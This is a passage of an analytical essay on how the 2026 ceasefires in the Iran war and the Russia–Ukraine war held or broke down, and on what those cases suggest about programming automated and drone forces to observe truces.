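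The two sides agreed to a two-week ceasefire on 7 April, Washington time. *Operations Epic Fury and Roaring Lion* (Cicurel, Tobin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Iran fired 155 missiles and drones at Israel and the Gulf states on 8 April, after the ceasefire began, and 14 drones the next day. Kuwait alone reported 28 drones on the first day, according to the *Daily Report* (2026) of Alma, an Israeli research centre.

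Iran had warned that word of the ceasefire would take time to reach its units. TWZ's *Questions Loom Over Iran Ceasefire* (2026) reports that Iran had deliberately decentralised its command to survive air attack, and that strikes and an internet blackout had damaged what central control remained. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *As US Announces Ceasefire with Iran, Pentagon Says Forces Will ‘Stay Ready’* (2026) quotes Hegseth suggesting that Iran send its remote troops a "carrier pigeon". American and Israeli attacks on Iran's command system presumably made the ceasefire slower to take hold. An attacker who expects to need a truce therefore has a reason to leave the enemy some way of sending a stop order.

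Cicurel and colleagues think Iran may have been unable to stop every launch at once and also had an incentive to let some continue, to influence the talks. The drop from 155 to 14 is consistent with either explanation. Flight time explains little of the continued attacks, because Kuwait was reporting new drones several hours after the announcement and a drone takes only an hour or two to cross from Iran. On the American side, at least one B-52 bomber returned to England with its weapons still under its wings, which suggests its crew received an order to turn back.

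The governments also disagreed about whether the ceasefire covered Lebanon. Pakistan, which mediated, said it did. Israel and the United States said it did not, and Israel carried out a very large wave of strikes there on the first day. To program machines for a truce, somebody has to enter its area, hour and forbidden targets. If the negotiators had needed to approve a single file containing these details, they would have discovered the disagreement before the ceasefire began, though they might then have failed to agree at all.

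ACLED's *Middle East Overview April 2026* (2026) reports that unidentified attackers also hit oil facilities on two Iranian islands after the ceasefire took effect, and that Israel denied responsibility. Drones make such attacks easier to deny because there is no pilot to capture. A government that can't identify the attacker may retaliate against the wrong party.

The later truces broke down through retaliation. Washington accused Iran of attacking a cargo ship in the Strait of Hormuz in June, shortly after the two countries signed a peace deal. The United States struck Iranian territory, and Iran attacked American targets in the Gulf and accused the United States of breaking the deal, as Al-Monitor's *Iran says US violated peace deal as both sides trade fire* (2026) describes. These steps took people several days, but automated forces with similar rules might complete them in minutes.

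In July, Iran said it had halted its attacks because the Americans had not struck for two nights. A halt of this kind needs no negotiation, but it shows little about either side's intentions. Al-Monitor's *Iran says halts Middle East attacks as US holds fire* (2026) mentions reports that dwindling munitions had restrained plans for further escalation, so the pause may have been partly to restock. By 12 August the war had resumed, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, August 12, 2026* (2026), and Iran was again presenting its attacks as defensive.

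### Russia and Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine have announced several truces in 2026, and most of the general ones failed within hours. Ukraine declared a ceasefire from midnight on 6 May and said it would mirror any Russian violation. Russia had declared its own for 8 and 9 May and threatened a massive missile strike on Kyiv if Ukraine attacked. The two ceasefires had no common starting hour, so neither declaration bound the other side. *Dueling Victory Day ceasefires for war in Ukraine collapse almost immediately* (Höller, 2026) reports that Russia launched 108 drones and three missiles on the first night of Ukraine's ceasefire.

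American mediators then arranged a joint ceasefire for 9 to 11 May. *Ukraine and Russia fight on despite US-mediated ceasefire* (Pruchnicka and Papachristou, 2026) reports that President Volodymyr Zelensky said Russia had refrained from large air and missile attacks but continued its assaults along the front. The Ukrainian military recorded 180 clashes in 24 hours, along with Russian attacks by one-way drones. Each army said it was only responding to the other.

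Long-range attacks may be easier to stop because a few headquarters order them, whereas thousands of drone crews at the front can see the enemy and consider themselves under threat. Russia was also advancing on the ground and may have preferred to continue. But Ukraine's long-range drones also seemed to stop quickly in October. They appeared not to attack Russian refineries on the night after Trump's surprise ceasefire announcement, according to The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Refinery Strikes Pause After Trump Ceasefire Announcement* (2026). One night without strikes is weak evidence, since bad weather or a gap between operations could also explain it.

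The violation counts are nearly useless for verification. Russia's defence ministry claimed 23,802 Ukrainian violations in just over two days of the May truce. After a 32-hour Easter truce, Ukraine accused Russia of 2,299 violations and later revised the figure to 10,721. Unless both sides agree beforehand whether ten drones over one village count as one violation or ten, no one can tell from such figures whether a truce is getting better or worse.

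Truces limited to one place have done better. In October, Melania Trump brokered a six-day ceasefire around Oleshky, a Russian-occupied town, so that aid could reach about 2,000 residents. *Ceasefire in Russian-occupied Ukrainian city holds for first 30 hours, officials say* (ABC News, 2026) reports that officials from both countries said there had been no violations in that time. *Ukraine and Russia bombard each other as Melania Trump ceasefire holds* (Pedler, 2026) reports that the truce was still holding the next day, when Russia said it had shot down 1,214 Ukrainian drones elsewhere in a single night. Both governments wanted to please Donald Trump and gave up little by sparing one town, so the Oleshky truce is weak evidence of whether they could stop fighting along the whole front.

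On 5 December another local ceasefire was in effect around the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. Strikes had cut the plant's external power line and left the plant dependent on diesel generators, and repair crews needed safe access, according to *Localized ceasefire in effect for crucial Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant repairs* (Hyatt, 2026). An automated force could probably keep a truce like this more easily than a general one, because its commanders could add the forbidden area to each drone's onboard map. Each drone would still need to know its location, which is difficult near a front where both armies jam satellite navigation.
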